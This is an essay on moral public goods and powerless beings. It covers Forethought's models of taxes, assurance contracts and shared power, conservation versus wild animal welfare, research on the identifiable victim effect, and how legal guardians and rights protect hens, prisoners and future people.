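Paul Christiano calls an outcome like better barns a moral public good, one that many people value a little on moral grounds but nobody finds worth paying for alone. He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. A coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving away a coin is worth only a hundredth of what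 it costs him. A tax of one coin on every noble is worth ten times what it costs him, because the peasants get a thousand coins. A noble who refuses to give on his own can therefore still sincerely vote for the tax.

The economist Milton Friedman described the idea before it had this name, writing in 1962 that the relief of poverty benefited him equally "whether I or someone else pays". *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, credits him with identifying it first. His reasoning applies to donors who care only about the recipient, but not to those who give for the warm glow.

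The hens pay nothing, so the figure of 500 leaves out no costs to the beings people care about, unlike the $300 for Alice and Bob's flat.

### Taxes, contracts and shared power

Forethought currently thinks that taxation is the best way to fund moral public goods, but it has two reservations. Taxes take money from people who don't value the good at all, and a cause that only a minority supports may get nothing. The hens do well under a tax if most of the 1,000 voters care about them slightly. If only 400 care, they may lose the vote, even though together they could pay for the barns and be glad they did.

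A voluntary contract would let the 400 go ahead without the rest. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. If everyone has to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block the contract. If only 90% have to sign, each person may hope that enough others will sign without her.

Forethought works out what would happen if 1,000 people each valued a dollar spent on the good at one cent. If 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and gets something worth $9 to her. She gains $8 by signing if exactly 899 others sign, because her signature then makes the difference, but she wastes $1 if at least 900 others sign. So she is indifferent between signing and not signing when

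8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(at least 900 others sign).

This holds if everybody signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only about 33% of the time.

The hens' supporters would succeed more often. Each of them values a dollar for the hens at 50 cents, so a successful contract is worth $450 to her, and the same calculation gives a success rate of about 99%. But a large gain for each person is not enough in a very large group. Forethought considers 100 million people who each value a dollar spent on the good at a thousandth of a cent. Success would be worth $900 to every signer, who would pay $1, yet the contract would succeed only 0.001% of the time, because one signature among so many hardly ever decides the result. Hume's pessimism about large groups seems justified, though it may apply only to groups larger than a thousand.

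Someone who expects such a contract may have a reason to stop caring beforehand, so that the organisers leave her out and others pay. Forethought is describing future people with the technology to change their own values, but people today can do something similar by avoiding information about how hens live.

Forethought also recommends distributing power widely, and supports this with a model of 10 billion people who have $100 trillion between them. They want basic goods, though less urgently as they get more. They also want private projects that nobody else values, such as simulated copies of themselves, and they put a tiny value on a shared good, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values a dollar spent on their private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

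| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dictator buys none of the shared good because he has nobody to share the cost with. When 10 billion people act together, each person's dollar is matched by nearly 10 billion dollars from the others, which is enough to outweigh the ratio of 5 billion.

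Forethought acknowledges that the result depends on what people want for themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 units to spend, and each person wants one unit of private goods and no more. A dictator takes one unit and spends the other 999 on the shared good. If 600 people divide the power, and each wants his own unit more than all 600 together want it spent on the shared good, they spend 600 units on themselves and 400 on the shared good. Forethought also considers people who spend a fixed share of their money on good causes, and thinks many people today behave this way. They would not give more if cooperation made their dollars go further.

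A legal duty to keep hens in decent barns works much like a tax, because it binds everyone at once. Suppose the barns and a guardian to inspect them cost each of the 1,000 people $1 a year. In a vote on abolishing the duty, each voter weighs a saving of $1 against a loss worth $50,000 to the hens. She has reason to keep the duty if she puts a weight above 0.00002 on the hens' interests, whereas she would need a weight of 0.02 to give on her own. The guardian therefore still depends on people's concern, but needs only a thousandth as much of it as voluntary giving does.

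This assumes that people vote according to what they want and understand the question. An egg producer who could lose thousands has good reason to campaign against the duty. A voter who cares slightly about hens has little reason to study the question, because her vote will rarely decide the outcome. Defending the guardian is then also a moral public good, so each of the guardian's supporters may leave it to the others.

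### Caring about the forest

Taxes and contracts don't help a being if people care about something that contains it rather than about the being itself. For example, conservationists want wilderness left untouched, while Tomasik thinks less plant growth would probably be better for the animals living there.

Suppose the 1,000 people give their dollars to extend a forest, and each dollar adds animals whose suffering makes their lives worth −50 on balance. The donors got what they wanted, but they did 50,000 of harm. If the animals' lives are worth +50 instead, the donors did 50,000 of good. They would have given the money in either case, because they wanted the forest. If people cooperate better, they can extend the forest further, which increases whichever effect it has on animals.

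The conservationists have a reasonable case, partly because their claim need not be about animal welfare. A person can value an old forest for its own sake, know that foxes tear rabbits apart in it, and still think it should exist. She may be wrong, but describing the rabbits' deaths doesn't refute her, because she has already taken them into account.

She can also question the −50. Tomasik calls himself a negative utilitarian, meaning he gives priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. Someone who gives more weight to a fox's play, meals and sleep may get a positive total for the same fox. He also asks whether animals have an implicit preference against dying, even if they have no idea of themselves as existing over time. If they do, a policy that lets plants die back will frustrate that preference in every animal that starves as a result. People also understand ecosystems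 poorly, which is a reason to hesitate before shrinking one. Tomasik recommends only methods that would do little harm to international cooperation, since his estimate leaves out the effects on global stability.

He imagines the conservationists replying that nature has a preference not to be disturbed, strong enough to outweigh quintillions of suffering animals. They would do better not to argue this, because a forest has no point of view from which to prefer anything, and they can value it without pretending it has preferences.

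This defence makes it doubtful that conservationists harm wild animals, but their concern is still not for the animals themselves. What conservationists want and what is good for the animals coincide when a factory wants to empty its tanks into a river, but may conflict when somebody proposes to vaccinate foxes.

Concern can also extend only to people or animals who resemble us. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a benefit to his nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone. If he can cooperate with either a billion fellow nationalists or all 10 billion people, he will choose the nationalists, because having ten times as many partners doesn't make up for valuing the benefits a hundredth as much. Beings outside the nation then get nothing from him, even though he gives them some weight.

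Legal standing could bring such conflicts into the open. If a court had to hear one guardian for the forest and another for the deer, it could not assume that protecting the forest also looks after the deer. But the deer's guardian would have to decide whether a hard life is better for a deer than no life, without being able to ask the deer. Whoever wrote her instructions would have settled much of the dispute in advance. A baby's guardian has an easier job, because nobody seriously doubts that babies want to be warm and fed. So direct representation corrects misdirected concern best where people already agree about what is good for the being but have been thinking about something else.

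### The child in the photograph

A person who wants hens to live well has reason to care about hens she will never see, but one who wants the feeling of having helped needs only to believe that she has helped. That feeling may come more easily if she can picture someone in particular. If so, a child in a photograph will get more help than an equally needy child who hasn't been photographed, and people not yet born will get the least.

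Psychologists have studied this as the identifiable victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, described a common belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save the same number of "statistical" victims, who are known only as a number. The effect is hard to isolate because a name and a story also give donors information about the victim. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, avoided this problem by telling people nothing about the victims and varying only whether they had already been chosen at random. In the laboratory, people were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been chosen than if they were about to be chosen. In a field study, people also gave more to victims who had already been chosen.

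In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, hoping to correct the inconsistency. People who had learned this gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. If this result is reliable, asking donors to treat everyone alike reduces help for identified victims without helping the rest.

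Later evidence makes the whole effect look much smaller. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of *r* = 0.05, which means that identifying the victim accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect appeared mainly in appeals for a single victim, or with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an online replication atlas's entry for the 2007 paper, lists one replication attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. They found no effect, and their confidence interval excluded anything above 0.3% of the variation.

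Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, report five studies with 7,996 participants. In the first, they asked Americans how much they would give towards Christmas presents for 20 kindergarten children from poor families, and showed half of the participants a picture of one of the girls. Those who saw the picture offered about 12% less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another study, participants given identifying details reported stronger feelings, but a separate group given the same details did not offer more money. In a study about childhood cancer, people offered less after reading a personal letter from a child's parents than after reading about a hospital's work.

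All these donations were hypothetical, so the results may not carry over to real money. But together with the failed replication, they give little support to the idea that a face makes people much more generous. They also suggest that we shouldn't expect too much from one proposal for helping future people. In Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don’t Exist Yet*, a researcher named Coleman suggests making their well-being "vivid and concrete and easy to imagine". That may well make readers feel more for future people, but it may not make them give up more, since stronger feelings didn't reliably come with larger offers in Moche and colleagues' studies.

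A more promising method, which doesn't appeal to feeling, is to ask people what they would give to one child before asking what they would give to a whole group. When Moche and colleagues did this with a group of 20 children, the average offer for all 20 nearly doubled. The first question seems to remind people that 20 children need more than one does.

These experiments provide limited evidence about powerless beings, because every participant received an appeal. Even when children were presented only as statistics, a researcher asked for money on their behalf. A pig in a closed shed usually has no one to ask for it, and neither does someone who will be born in 200 years. Whether somebody asks may matter much more than whether the donor sees a face. Distance in time may matter too. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* describes earlier research in which people who discounted money more heavily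 for socially distant others also discounted it more heavily for their future selves. It adds that the two kinds of distance do not necessarily compound, so people may not apply the full discount for both to a future stranger.

A guardian seems most useful against this kind of neglect. She is paid to look inside the shed and must go even when nobody else is thinking about the pigs. People need to care enough to create her post, but they don't have to keep caring about each pig. However, the pigs can't complain about a lazy guardian or replace her, as a client could with a lawyer. Such a guardian leaves them no better off than having none, and people who feel they have dealt with the problem may stop looking. Unannounced inspections and published reports would help, but only if somebody reads the reports. Even this check is weak for future people, because nobody alive now will see how well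 their guardian did.

### When people want the harm

People who are indifferent to hens harm them only when it is useful. If decent barns cost no more than bad ones, or a cheaper substitute for eggs became available, they would have no reason to keep harming them. A person who wanted the hens to suffer would harm them anyway, and might even pay to do so.

When officials counted other people's dislike of Ben, he still had some protection because they also gave weight to his own gains. A being whose own welfare has no weight doesn't have that protection, so if other people's hostility toward it outweighs their concern, its suffering counts as a gain.

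Suppose we reverse the sign in the first example, so that 1,000 people each put a weight of −0.01 on the welfare of a prisoner who cannot vote, and a dollar spent on making his cell worse harms him by 50. Nobody will pay alone, because that harm is worth only 0.5 to each person. But if everyone pays $1, the total harm is worth 500 to each of them. Free-riding therefore protects the prisoner from spite, just as it keeps help from the hens. A tax or contract that gets people to fund help for the hens can also get them to fund harm to the prisoner.

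Forethought admits that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively or to satisfy shared sadism. It doesn't expect this to outweigh the good that cooperation does, because most people's values are not directly opposed. That is plausible for hens, which suffer mostly because people like cheap eggs, but less reassuring for prisoners or for the children of a minority that the majority despises.

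Concern for powerless beings can make them targets. Suppose Ben, who has no feelings about animals, threatens to harm some by 10 unless Ann pays him. She puts a weight of 0.3 on their welfare, so she would pay up to 3 to prevent it. If she didn't care, he would gain nothing by making the threat. Forethought notes that cooperation might make it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike, though it doubts that the group would end up worse off on balance. The animals, by contrast, would be safer if nobody cared about them. If Ann refuses and Ben carries out his threat, she loses 3 and they lose 10.

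A legal right helps with both problems. If the law forbids Ben to harm the animals, Ann has no need to pay him, and if it limits how harshly the state may treat prisoners, the satisfaction the public would get from worse cells no longer matters. Dworkin wanted rights to protect people from other citizens' contempt in this way. The judges and inspectors who enforce such a right do not have to like the prisoner. They may act because it is their job, or because they think officials should follow the law, which is closer to what Sen called commitment than to sympathy. A being's safety then depends less on people's feelings about it, since officials who feel no concern for it can still enforce a law passed by people who did.

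Legal protection still depends on how many people care about the prisoner, because a hostile majority can change the law. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people want him to suffer and 400 want to protect him. The 600 can repeal an ordinary law, but not a constitutional duty that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal. If 700 turn against him, they can repeal the duty too. The constitution therefore reduces the support he needs from about half of the people to about a third, but it can't remove the need for support. Opponents who are too few to repeal the duty may still have the votes to cut the budget of the guardian appointed to protect him, or to give the post to somebody who shares their views.

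If adopting the duty also takes a two-thirds majority, its supporters need that majority only once and can keep the duty in place with much less support. This helps protect beings whose popularity rises and falls, but it also preserves any mistakes the first majority made about what deserved protection. For example, a constitutional duty to leave nature untouched could prevent later generations from vaccinating wild foxes.
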